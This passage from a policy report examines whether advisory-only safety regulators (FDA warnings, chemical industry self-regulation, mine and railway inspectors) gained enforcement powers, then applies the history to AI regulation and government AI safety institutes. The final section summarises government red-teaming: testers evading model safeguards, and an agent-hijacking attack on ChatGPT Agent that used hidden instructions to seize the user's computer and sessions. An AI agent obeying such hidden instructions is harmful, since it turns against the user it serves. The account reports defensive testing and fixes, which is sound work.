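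For the 20 warnings that did not concern the dose, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8 per cent over 11 months (margin of error 0.7 to 10.9 per cent). Prescriptions fell by more than 10 per cent after five of these warnings, and fell by 5 per cent or less, or rose, after twelve. The researchers left out warnings that came within six months of another intervention, such as a second warning. This made the effect of a single warning easier to isolate, but may have excluded some of the most effective campaigns. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and Dorsey, 2012), an older review of 49 studies of FDA warnings, found that repeated warnings tended to have larger, though slower, effects.

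De Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes*, did not find in 60 studies of European warning letters that doctors responded more reliably when the danger was greater. They rated only 30 of 103 outcomes as high impact, meaning that at least three-quarters of the analyses of that outcome showed the intended effect.

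#### Side effects of warnings

Doctors sometimes followed part of a warning but acted against the rest. In January 2013 the FDA advised lower doses of the sleeping drug zolpidem because it could impair people's thinking. Doctors moved towards weaker tablets, but patients received more of them, and Morrow and colleagues estimated that the total amount dispensed was about 18 per cent higher than it would have been without the warning.

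Other warnings reduced prescribing, but not in the way regulators had advised. British and Australian advisories about the diabetes drug pioglitazone singled out people at higher risk of bladder cancer. Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues, in *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, found that use fell substantially in the whole population, but not selectively in the higher-risk groups. Dusetzina and colleagues found that when the FDA asked doctors to monitor patients more closely, doctors generally prescribed less of the drug and increased their monitoring only slightly and briefly.

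The most disputed case is antidepressants for young people. From 2003 the FDA warned that these drugs might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and in 2005 it added its strongest label warning. It wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) reviewed 34 studies and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. The only one of the 11 that measured monitoring found no evidence that it had increased. According to The Hospitalist, visits to doctors for depression fell by 20 to 40 per cent and antidepressant use by 20 to 50 per cent. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs and deaths by suicide then rose.

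The drop in care is better established than its link to the rise in suicides. The warnings covered the whole country at once, so researchers had no comparison group of similar young Americans whose doctors had not heard the warnings. Other causes may explain part of the rise.

The FDA's warnings about varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, may also have done harm by leading some patients to go on smoking. Use of the drug among patients in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38 per cent after the warnings, according to *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications*. Weatherburn and colleagues found that, in the few studies that measured health outcomes after British warnings, the targeted harms fell by 10 per cent on average, while unintended harms rose by 7 per cent.

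These studies are mostly about users, such as doctors, who can often switch to another drug easily. A manufacturer that follows advice about its own product may lose sales or have to pay for a redesign, so producers would probably respond less readily than doctors do.

### Who joins a voluntary programme

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so members differ from non-members before the programme begins. It can look effective if clean companies join because they have to change little, or useless if dirty companies join to protect their reputations.

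The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after years of falling public trust and the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. All members had to adopt six codes of practice, which told them to reduce their pollution but did not say by how much. Companies assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

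King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. By law, the facilities reported their toxic emissions to the EPA. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and type of production. With this comparison, a large paint factory would not look worse than a small one merely because it made more paint.

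Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, well known, or more polluting than others in the same line of business. In the railway cases, by contrast, the worst-equipped company held out. A company could gain respectability by signing up to Responsible Care without changing much.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox were cautious about this result because members might have differed in ways the study could not measure. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But this method can estimate the effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. At most, the study shows that the programme did not make members improve faster.

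The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so the association could easily have claimed Responsible Care as a large success. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn attention to companies outside it and made them improve. If so, that benefit would make the programme look less effective in a comparison of members with non-members.

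#### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA began a voluntary programme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. Almost 1,300 companies joined, and total releases met the second target a year early. However, the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, so it counted reductions from the three years before the programme existed. It also counted cuts by companies that never joined.

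Later evaluations tried to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company it attracted. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) estimated how likely each chemical company was to join, based on its characteristics, and allowed for this when comparing releases. They found that joining reduced releases. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) also corrected for self-selection, but weighted the chemicals by their danger to health and left out two that the law was already phasing out because they damaged the ozone layer. In several important industries, she found no reduction from joining. Her result is more relevant to safety, because a company can cut many tons of a mild chemical while releasing as much as before of a dangerous one.

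### Evidence for the reserve threat

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* why a company might cut pollution when no law requires it. Citizens who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which is expensive. Companies can therefore avoid a law by cutting pollution just enough that what citizens would still gain from one is not worth the expense of lobbying. Both sides may benefit, since neither has to pay for a political campaign. But the companies stop once the threat of a law is gone, which may be well short of what a law would have required.

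To test the idea, the three economists used membership of conservation groups in each American state as a measure of the threat of regulation. Toxic releases fell faster in states with higher membership. This is some of the best statistical evidence that a reserve threat works, though the measure is indirect. States with many conservationists may also have stricter inspectors, more demanding customers, or managers who care more about pollution, and any of these could produce the same pattern even if no company feared a new law.

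The nuclear power industry is a more direct example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute had no legal powers, but it could pass what it knew to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute passed on information twice, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the institute highly successful.

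That comparison with Responsible Care is only suggestive, because the nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less with one another. King wrote in a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check whether members comply. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrusted. These were presumably also the industries with the most reason to expect a law.

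### How 90 per cent adoption can leave most of the risk

Suppose an industry has 100 companies and a regulator recommends a safety measure that cuts a company's accidents by 80 per cent. Ninety companies adopt it. Without the measure, each of them would average one serious accident every hundred years. Each of the ten companies that do not adopt it averages one every ten years.

Before any company adopts the measure, the expected number of accidents is 1.9 a year, with 0.9 from the ninety companies and 1.0 from the ten. After the ninety adopt it, their expected number falls to 0.18, while that of the ten stays at 1.0. The total is then 1.18, so 62 per cent of the original risk remains although 90 per cent of companies have adopted the measure. If the last ten also adopted it, they would prevent 0.80 accidents a year, more than the 0.72 that the first ninety prevented.

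The answer depends on how much more dangerous the holdouts are.

| Danger of each holdout, compared with an ordinary company | Share of the original risk that remains |
|---|---|
| The same | 28% |
| 3 times | 40% |
| 10 times | 62% |
| 20 times | 75% |

With these assumptions, more than half the risk remains once a holdout is about five and a half times as dangerous as an ordinary company. But real holdouts may not be dangerous at all. Some ignore a recommendation because it would do little for them. A railway that runs two trains a day, for example, might reasonably decline an expensive signalling system. Adoption rates don't show how many holdouts are like this and how many are reckless.

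Companies may also join a voluntary programme without becoming safer, as Responsible Care suggests. If the ten dangerous companies sign up but change nothing, the adoption rate rises to 100 per cent while the expected number of accidents across the industry stays at 1.18 a year.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a regulator that can only advise with a similar one that can give orders. OSHA had fined the companies it publicised. Los Angeles health inspectors could close a dirty restaurant, and the drug regulators could take a medicine off the market. The EPA asked for voluntary cuts from companies it regulated under other laws. These companies and doctors knew that the same agency might follow up with an order, as Peloton knew when it read the warning about its treadmill. Responsible Care had no such agency behind its codes, but a trade association ran it, and a public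 body with independent inspectors might have done better.

Good comparisons are scarce because legislatures often grant powers after a disaster or when advice has failed. The regulators with the strongest powers therefore tend to oversee the most dangerous industries, so a simple comparison could make enforcement look harmful. Following one agency over time, as with the Bureau of Mines, does not separate the effect of a new power from the effect of the explosion that led Congress to grant it.

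Researchers would need a cutoff for legal powers like the one OSHA used for press releases. The American mine safety law of 1952 may have created one, because federal inspectors could order men out of an underground mine with 15 workers below ground but could only advise a mine with 14. Comparing accidents in mines just above and just below that limit would come close to the missing test of legal powers. Researchers would first have to check whether owners had kept their crews at 14 to avoid such orders.

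## Comparison across cases: what brought enforcement power

Disasters alone don't explain why regulators gain enforcement power, since some gained it without a disaster and others have stayed advisory through many. Congress did let federal inspectors order miners out of dangerous mines only after 119 men had died at West Frankfort, and the Armagh collision and the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths also came shortly before new powers.

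### Twelve cases compared

The last column of the table measures time from the disaster if there was one, and otherwise from whatever most directly prompted the law.

| Body | Years without enforcement power | Disaster before its creation | Disaster before its powers | Draft law ready? | Industry's position | Event to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts railroad commission | Up to 13 (1869–1882) | None known | Revere, but with no clear link | Not known | Let the 1869 bill pass for fear of a harsher one | No clear event |
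| British railway inspectors, over existing lines | 49 (1840–1889) | None known | Armagh | Minister had promised one | Mixed; poorer companies wanted help with the cost | 79 days |
| US Bureau of Mines | 42 (1910–1952), apart from temporary powers in 1946–47 | Monongah and Cherry | West Frankfort | Safety code in use since 1946 | Had opposed even a right of entry in 1940 | 208 days |
| US food and drug chemists | 19 (1887–1906) | None | None; *The Jungle* caused a scandal | Under discussion for nearly two decades | Split; some large firms in favour | About 4 months |
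| FDA, over untested drugs | 32 (1906–1938) | None | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes, but without the clause on new drugs | Wanted a weak law | 257 days |
| British drug safety committee | 7 (1964–1971) | Thalidomide | No new one | Minister had promised one | Cooperative | About 7 years |
| US product safety commission | 2 (1968–1970) | None | None | Yes, the commission's own | Mostly accepted a federal role | 28 months from its report |
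| Capital Issues Committee | Under 1 (1918) | None | Crash of 1929 | Yes, from about 1919 | Bankers had endorsed the committee | About 3½ years |
| Bank of England, over fringe banks | Decades, to 1979 | None | Banking crisis of 1973 | European directive from 1977 | Opposition faded after the crisis | About 5 years |
| Takeover Panel | 38 (1968–2006) | None | None | European directive from 2004 | Preferred to stay without a law | About 2 years from the directive |
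| US Bureau of Corporations | 11 (1903–1914) | None | None; a court ruling in 1911 | Senate committee proposal in 1913 | Some large firms had cooperated | About 3 years |
| National Transportation Safety Board | 59 so far (1967–2026) | None known | Many, including Chatsworth | None | Railroads objected to the cost of its advice | No powers granted |

In five of the twelve cases, enforcement power went to someone other than the warning-only regulator. British ministers took over drug licensing. New agencies received the powers that the product safety commission, the Bureau of Corporations and the Capital Issues Committee had lacked. After the Chatsworth collision, Congress ordered railroads to install train control but did not change the safety board's powers. A warning-only regulator can therefore persuade a government that enforcement is needed without gaining the power itself.

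The three intervals in days come from these dates:

- Armagh: the collision was on 12 June 1889 and the Act became law on 30 August. That is 18 days left in June, 31 in July and 30 in August, or 79.
- West Frankfort: the explosion was on 21 December 1951 and the Act became law on 16 July 1952. That is 10 + 31 + 29 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 30 + 16 = 208 days, since 1952 was a leap year.
- Elixir Sulfanilamide: the American Medical Association heard of the deaths on 11 October 1937 and the President signed the Act on 25 June 1938. That is 20 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 28 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 25 = 257 days.

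These intervals leave out the years of preparation before the disasters. The Board of Trade had been urging the railways to adopt continuous brakes for twelve years when the 1889 Act passed, and the drug bill had been before Congress for more than four years when the elixir went on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Act, which followed no disaster, took 28 months from draft to law, less than half the time the drug bill took.

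### Is a disaster necessary?

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), an article on the 1938 drug law, notes that scholars of regulation commonly say new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this account, a dramatic event shows the public what can happen in an unregulated market, and the outcry drives politicians to act. A rival account, capture theory, holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

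Carpenter and Sin's examples of tragedies include the Bhopal gas leak and the birth defects from thalidomide, but also Ralph Nader's report on car safety and Upton Sinclair's novel. If a book can count as a tragedy, the claim is nearly impossible to disprove, because somebody publishes something alarming before almost every safety law. If a tragedy has to be an event that kills or ruins many people within a short time, the claim can be tested, and it turns out to be false.

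The Consumer Product Safety Commission got its powers after hearings about injuries that had mostly happened one at a time. The Federal Trade Commission replaced the Bureau of Corporations after an argument over a Supreme Court decision, and the Takeover Panel gained legal force because European law required it. The cause of Britain's Medicines Act is less clear. Thalidomide had put drug safety on the agenda, but Parliament passed the Act seven years later, when the voluntary committee was reporting full cooperation from manufacturers.

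The cases better fit a narrower claim, that a disaster may be close to necessary when a law would make firms rebuild what they already have. Owners of British railways and American coal mines faced expensive changes to their existing property, and both groups became subject to binding orders only after accidents that killed many people at once. A product safety standard threatens less existing investment because it mostly applies to goods that a company has yet to make. But two industries are not much evidence, and by 1883 Michigan's railroad commissioner could already order repairs and stop trains.

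### Is a disaster enough?

Centralia is the best evidence that a disaster alone does not bring enforcement power. After it, Congress let the inspectors' temporary power to close mines lapse and told them only to report violations. Four years later, after a similar number of deaths at West Frankfort, Congress gave inspectors the power to issue orders. By then it had tried leaving enforcement to the states, with poor results.

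A larger death toll doesn't reliably bring stronger powers either. Monongah, the deadliest American mine disaster, helped lead to a research bureau whose staff had no right to enter a mine. Steamboats are a more extreme case. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law review note on what old safety laws can teach AI regulators, traces three federal steamboat Acts and the wrecks that came before them.

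| Steamboat | Deaths | Next steamboat Act | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moselle, April 1838 | About 150 | July 1838 | 73 days |
| Henry Clay, July 1852 | At least 70 | August 1852 | 33 days |
| Sultana, April 1865 | Probably over 1,700 | February 1871 | Almost 6 years |

The Sultana was the deadliest maritime disaster in American history, but Congress took longest to respond to it. Most of the dead were Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prison camps, and the boat exploded near Memphis less than two weeks after Abraham Lincoln's assassination. The Henry Clay was lost just outside New York City, and Lindsey suggests it became national news because of its location and its many wealthy and prominent victims. If so, lawmakers were responding to publicity more than to the number of deaths.

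Legislators can also respond to a disaster by demanding information, as they did after Centralia. On 29 November 1979, eight months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 161 for an amendment making the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report which reactors complied with particular safety rules. The same day, it voted 254 to 135 against an amendment to halt new construction permits for six months. After the Bhopal gas leak, Congress required American factories to report their toxic emissions each year, but the law did not limit them. Disclosure costs firms less than a prohibition and lets politicians say that they have acted, so warning-only regulators should probably expect it often.

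### Bills already in preparation

The remaining possibility is that disasters speed up and reshape laws people were already working on. In the best-known theory of this kind, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that usually run separately: problems officials notice, proposals specialists develop, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when the three come together, and advocates then have a short time to attach their proposal to the problem.

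Kingdon's work popularised the term "focusing event". *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, says that such events can reveal harms, mobilise people and open a policy window, but that their effects vary by time and field. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some changed policy. In a later paper, Birkland describes focusing events as giving advocates rhetorical devices to argue more effectively, which suggests that disasters are useful mainly to people who already know what they want.

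The 1938 drug law is a good test because one of its drafters, Cavers, left a detailed account. He wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that in the five years the law took to pass there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". The votes support him, since both chambers passed versions before the elixir existed, the Senate in May 1935 and March 1937 and the House in June 1936. The 1936 bill died because the two chambers could not agree on which agency should police advertising.

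The industry wanted a law that would satisfy the public without changing much about how it did business. According to Cavers, its leaders feared that defeating the bill outright would damage customers' goodwill and lead to another campaign. The reformers spent most of their effort on keeping the bill strong.

Historians at the FDA give the deaths a larger role. The FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* says that the outcry pushed the bill through Congress, and Junod doubts that anyone can say when, or even whether, it would have passed without public support. Cavers helped write the bill and recounted its history soon after it passed, when its passage may have looked more certain than it had been. But he was also well placed to know how close the two sides were. Even without the deaths, some law would probably have passed within a few years, though it might have been a poor one.

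The deaths had a much clearer effect on what the law contained than on its chances of passing. The officials and lawyers who drafted the 1933 bill had kept to the FDA's existing role of catching violations after they happened. Cavers thought anything more ambitious, such as a general licensing system, would have been politically impossible. He conceded that even the original bill might not have prevented the elixir disaster. After the disaster, on 5 May 1938, the Senate passed without debate a bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had found them safe. Congress added a similar clause to the main bill.

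This effect hardly extended beyond drugs. In January 1938, three months after the deaths, the House voted to leave the advertising of food, drugs and cosmetics to the Federal Trade Commission, which could only order the advertiser to stop for most first offences. On 1 June the House approved a clause that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts suspend a regulation nationwide. Apple growers wanted the clause because they objected to federal limits on pesticide residues. The Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept the clause, and negotiators from the two chambers weakened it only in the last days. Given these fights, Ballentine seems to overstate how much Congress had settled when he says it had resolved most of the arguments by 1937.

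Kingdon's theory fits some of this well. The bill was ready, and the deaths created an opportunity to pass it. Thalidomide gave American reformers another opportunity in 1962. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that Congress then made companies show that a drug was effective, not just safe, although nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked. Companies now also had to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug.

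But the theory is better at explaining what happened than at predicting it. The most important new power of 1938 was missing from the bill that reformers had spent four years defending. In 1947, despite a disaster, a written code and a trained inspectorate, Congress gave the inspectors no power to issue orders. Supporters of the theory could blame that year's politics, perhaps correctly, but if they can do so whenever a law fails, an adviser can't use the theory to predict whether a disaster will bring new powers.

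### What disasters do to votes

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, tested whether disasters change how legislators vote. He collected 380 votes on environmental bills in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen were on bills connected with a recent event: Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill or the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal, New York. He compared each member's votes on those bills with the same member's votes on unrelated environmental bills in the same year.

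Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalist side on the fifteen bills, so the disasters do not appear to have won them over. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, perhaps because they opposed the bills but did not want voters to know.

Kahn attributes the fall in support to more ambitious bills. Their sponsors had taken the environmentalist side in about 73 per cent of their votes, compared with 57 per cent for the sponsors of other bills. For votes up to 1998, support fell by 3.3 points. Once he allowed for the sponsor's record, the fall was less than one point, too small to distinguish from zero. Disasters seem to have encouraged committed environmentalists to ask for more without making other members much more willing to agree.

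The average combines events with very different results. Support was 15 points higher than usual on Love Canal bills and 27 points lower on Chernobyl bills. Two House votes on raising the limits on nuclear companies' liability for accidents allow a more direct comparison, because one took place in 1975, before both nuclear accidents, and the other in 1987, after them. Among the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting the increase to opposing it, and only five switched the other way.

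The study probably understates what disasters can do. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, selected the 380 votes and usually left out measures that nearly everyone supported. The data omit, for example, the House's 350 to 10 vote after Three Mile Island to spend more on training inspectors stationed at nuclear plants. The study also misses cases where a bill reached the floor only because of a disaster. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for about 15 years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and it passed a law the next year.

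Kahn found that disasters draw attention to an issue, though not for long. Three Mile Island came up in congressional hearings 52 times in 1979 and 1980, but only three times in 1987 and 1988. New York Times coverage of the disasters fell to almost nothing within three years. The British government took more than four years after thalidomide to say that legislation was necessary, so an issue can survive this loss of attention if officials keep working on it. A regulator that starts drafting only after an accident may finish when few people are still paying attention.

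### Ignored warnings and willing firms

If a regulator can show that its warnings were ignored, an accident can become an argument for giving it enforcement power. When Parliament debated the 1889 Act, it had sixteen years of returns showing how little some railways had done. The Great Northern of Ireland was a visible holdout, so ministers could ask for power over "backward" companies without accusing the whole industry. By 1952, the Bureau of Mines had a similar record of ignored recommendations.

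Such a record helps but is not essential. Regulators gained enforcement power even though nobody had warned the elixir's manufacturer about its solvent and British drug companies had cooperated. A holdout may also have enough political support to be exempted from the law. The 1952 Act exempted small mines, which were the most likely to have ignored the Bureau's advice on rock dust.

Support from larger firms may explain why some laws passed without a disaster. Businesses accepted a federal product safety regulator in 1972 partly because they wanted to avoid conflicting local rules. According to Lindsey, the big meatpackers at first resisted federal inspection but came to support it in 1906, after *The Jungle* had damaged trust in their meat. They also insisted that taxpayers pay for the inspectors. Rules that apply equally to all firms can favour the firms that ask for them. Inspection helped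 the big meatpackers sell meat, while smaller competitors found the other costs of compliance harder to bear.

Firms like these did not help the drug bill much. Cavers thought the producers who stood to gain from higher standards were more worried about the new burdens. The opposition was also spread unusually widely, because food, drug and cosmetics makers were mostly small or medium-sized and every member of the House had some in his district. Newspapers, which depended on advertisements for these products, gave the bill little coverage. An industry of a few large companies would have fewer local allies, although it might have more money and better access to ministers.

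Agencies can also prepare for these opportunities. In 1933, when Rexford Tugwell, a new official at the Department of Agriculture, asked the head of the FDA about the 1906 Act, the agency already had years of examples of the Act's weaknesses. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, describes officials who exploited opportunities to expand their influence. The reviewer regards this as a reason for suspicion. It also means that an agency's account of why it needed more power is evidence from an interested party.

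### Courts and treaties

Courts can prompt new powers by ruling that a law covers less than people had assumed. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the food and drug law did not cover false promises of a cure, which led Congress to amend the law the following year. In 1931 the Court held that the Federal Trade Commission could not stop a false advertisement without showing harm to competition. Congress removed that requirement in 1938. Such changes tend to be narrow because they repair the gap the court identified. The ruling that led Congress to create the Federal Trade Commission is an exception, probably because it left the meaning of the whole antitrust law to judges.

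Of the routes to enforcement power, an outside legal obligation depends least on the regulator's own record. Neither European directive in the table required Britain to show that its informal methods had failed, and the Takeover Panel received legal powers despite its good reputation. Such an obligation requires an international body that can bind its members, and the governments concerned must first agree to it, which can take years.

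### The selection problem

Historians mostly write about regulators that became powerful. A committee that published reports for five years and then closed may leave only a few boxes of papers in an archive. Any list of well-known cases, including the twelve in the table, will therefore contain too many successes.

Suppose a country has had 50 warning-only regulators, and that their histories turned out as follows.

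| | Gained powers | Stayed advisory or closed | Share that gained powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a disaster in their field | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| Had no disaster | 2 | 10 | 17% |

We can't tell how much disasters matter from only the regulators that gained powers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten regulators gained powers, eight of them after a disaster, but that a disaster raised a regulator's chance of gaining powers only from 17 to 21 per cent. A historian who studied only those ten might conclude that disasters are what matters, because the study would leave out the regulators that had a disaster and gained nothing, who were the majority of those that had one. The same ten successes would also be consistent with disasters having a large effect.

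Coal mining adds a further difficulty, because mines exploded so often in the first half of the twentieth century that a mining law passed in almost any year would have followed a recent explosion. Historians also tend to link laws to disasters that happened shortly before them, which makes short gaps look typical. Kahn's study has a related weakness, because he chose five events that had received enormous publicity. He notes that a chemical spill at Basel in 1986, which killed vast numbers of fish in the Rhine, received little American coverage.

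The waiting times in the table are also biased, because they come mostly from bodies whose wait has ended. A regulator that is still waiting has no final figure. The National Transportation Safety Board has gone 59 years without enforcement power, longer than any known waiting time in the table. Averaging only the completed waits would make enforcement power look more likely and quicker to arrive than it is.

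A better study would list every advisory safety body that a few governments created in a given period and follow all of them, including those that closed. It would also record disasters in each field, whether or not a law followed. Until then, the cases can disprove claims that a disaster is always necessary or always enough, since that takes only one clear counterexample, but they can't show how much a disaster raises the odds of gaining enforcement power.

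### Laws written in haste

A law passed soon after a disaster may fit that disaster too closely. The 1889 Act left out wagon couplings, and the 1952 mining Act left out most causes of death in coal mines. The hazards left out of both Acts mostly killed workers one at a time.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 2007, first published in 1999) describes how public alarm can reinforce itself. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples. News coverage supplies the examples, and growing concern then leads to more coverage. The paper treats Love Canal as a leading case. Reports about it filled the national news in the late summer and autumn of 1978, and in 1980 Congress created Superfund, a programme to clean up abandoned waste sites.

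Superfund had cost the government about $30 billion by 2000. Kahn cites a study by Michael Greenstone and Justin Gallagher that compared house prices near cleaned-up sites with prices near similar sites that the programme had not cleaned. They found no clear difference. That is a poor result for such an expensive programme, but it does not prove that the money was wasted, because home buyers may have doubted that the cleaned-up sites were safe.

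Speed alone does not explain why some of these laws were bad. Congress passed the 1838 steamboat Act 73 days after the Moselle exploded, and it was vague. It required inspectors to check that boilers were safe without defining "safe", and it relied on district judges to find inspectors who understood steamboats but had no financial interest in building them. Congress took less than half that time to pass the 1852 Act after the Henry Clay was lost, yet this Act specified boiler materials, pressure tests and licences for engineers. By then Congress had fourteen more years of accidents to learn from, and such a detailed law was probably in preparation before the wreck.

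Even so, the 1852 Act left enforcement to local officials. The Sultana sailed with a badly repaired boiler and far more passengers than it could safely carry. In 1871 Congress passed a law creating a central inspection service, and the Coast Guard still traces its marine safety work to that law.

Parliament was able to legislate both quickly and well after Armagh because the inspectors' years of advice had given it a tested standard to adopt. Developing such a standard may be the most useful thing a regulator can do while it has no power, although it doesn't help the people who die before the standard becomes law.

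### How writers apply the history to AI

Lindsey uses the steamboat laws and others to criticise California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

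One of Lindsey's comparisons works well. The 1906 drug law dealt mainly with a medicine's ingredients rather than its effects, and the California bill likewise defined dangerous models by the computing power and money that went into training them. Lindsey cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a training run at the bill's computing threshold would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A model could then exceed the computing threshold but fall outside the bill because its training cost too little. The bill let officials change the computing threshold starting in 2027 but did not let them lower the cost threshold.

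The comparison with Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is weaker. The Act required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and set a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament wrote the rules for steam engines of up to 14 tons, but they still applied when much lighter motor cars appeared, and they lasted until 1896. Lindsey reports the common view that this cost Britain its early lead in car making, but says proving it is beyond the note's scope. Horse-drawn carriage operators and railway companies had also lobbied for the Act, so it may be better evidence of competitors using safety law to protect themselves than of legislators acting too early.

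The lessons also conflict. Lindsey faults the 1838 Act for leaving the details to inspectors and the 1865 Act for specifying details that soon went out of date. The proposed answer is an expert central agency that can revise its rules, like the steamboat service of 1871. Yet the note criticises the California bill for leaving technical details to a new board. The difference is presumably how expert and independent the board would be, but three or four old laws are not enough evidence to settle that question.

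All of Lindsey's historical examples became law, so they show how a statute can go wrong but not whether advice would have done better. Britain's voluntary drug committee would have been a useful comparison. The California bill is modest evidence on the role of disasters. The legislature passed it without an AI disaster to prompt it, but the governor then vetoed it.

The AI Now Institute is more cautious in its comparison, arguing that the FDA's methods suit particular uses of AI, where a tester can check whether a product works and is safe. They suit the underlying general-purpose models less well, because nobody can list in advance all the harms such a model might cause. For those models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole financial system. It also warns that the FDA's dependence on industry fees gives companies influence over the agency.

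Its most useful historical point is that pre-market power produces knowledge. Companies like the elixir's manufacturer had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until they needed evidence to enter the market. But Britain's voluntary drug committee also got companies to submit their evidence, so a credible threat held in reserve can produce some of the same information, at least for a few years.

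These lessons are about what powers do once a regulator has them. The institute's own experience is relevant to how a regulator gets them. It began the project in early 2023, when company leaders and officials were calling for stronger rules on AI before release. By July 2024 it thought any pre-market enforcement seemed "like a distant prospect". Congress had spent months on discussions centred on the industry and was still sharply divided.

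## The record of AI safety institutes so far

Britain and the United States began testing advanced AI models without a pre-market law, by asking developers for access. By March 2026 Britain's AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, signed access agreements with the major developers and hired over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department has budgeted £240 million for the institute to continue its work. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and got its present name in June 2025.

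The two institutes have warned developers, users, other public bodies and politicians. Most of their effort has gone into developers.

### Warnings to developers

In a pre-release test, the developer lets the institute use a model, sometimes with some of its safeguards switched off. The testers measure how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and they try to get round the safeguards meant to prevent this. They send their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix, when to release the model and how much to say about the test in its published report on the model.

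The arrangement requires little, as an early example shows. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got round its built-in safeguards in most cases, although they noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models. Anthropic had put the model on sale four weeks before the report came out, so the finding did not stop the release, and customers did not learn of it beforehand.

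The institutes can point to many flaws that developers later fixed. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with before release. Both companies gave examples in September 2025. Anthropic wrote that government testers had disguised harmful conversations in a way that its detection systems missed. It redesigned those systems to deal with the whole type of attack, not just the one example.

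#### From finding to repair: ChatGPT Agent

The clearest repair on record involved OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system released in July 2025 that can use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system was built, and kept testing it after release.

1. CAISI's testers found two new flaws in the software. OpenAI's other protections should have made them useless to an attacker.
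2. The testers got past those protections with agent hijacking, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of the user.
3. The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.
4. CAISI told OpenAI, which says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

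According to the same OpenAI account, AISI also tested safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its software and retrained some of its monitoring systems. OpenAI had given the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, as well as models with some refusals removed, which an outside hacker would not have had.

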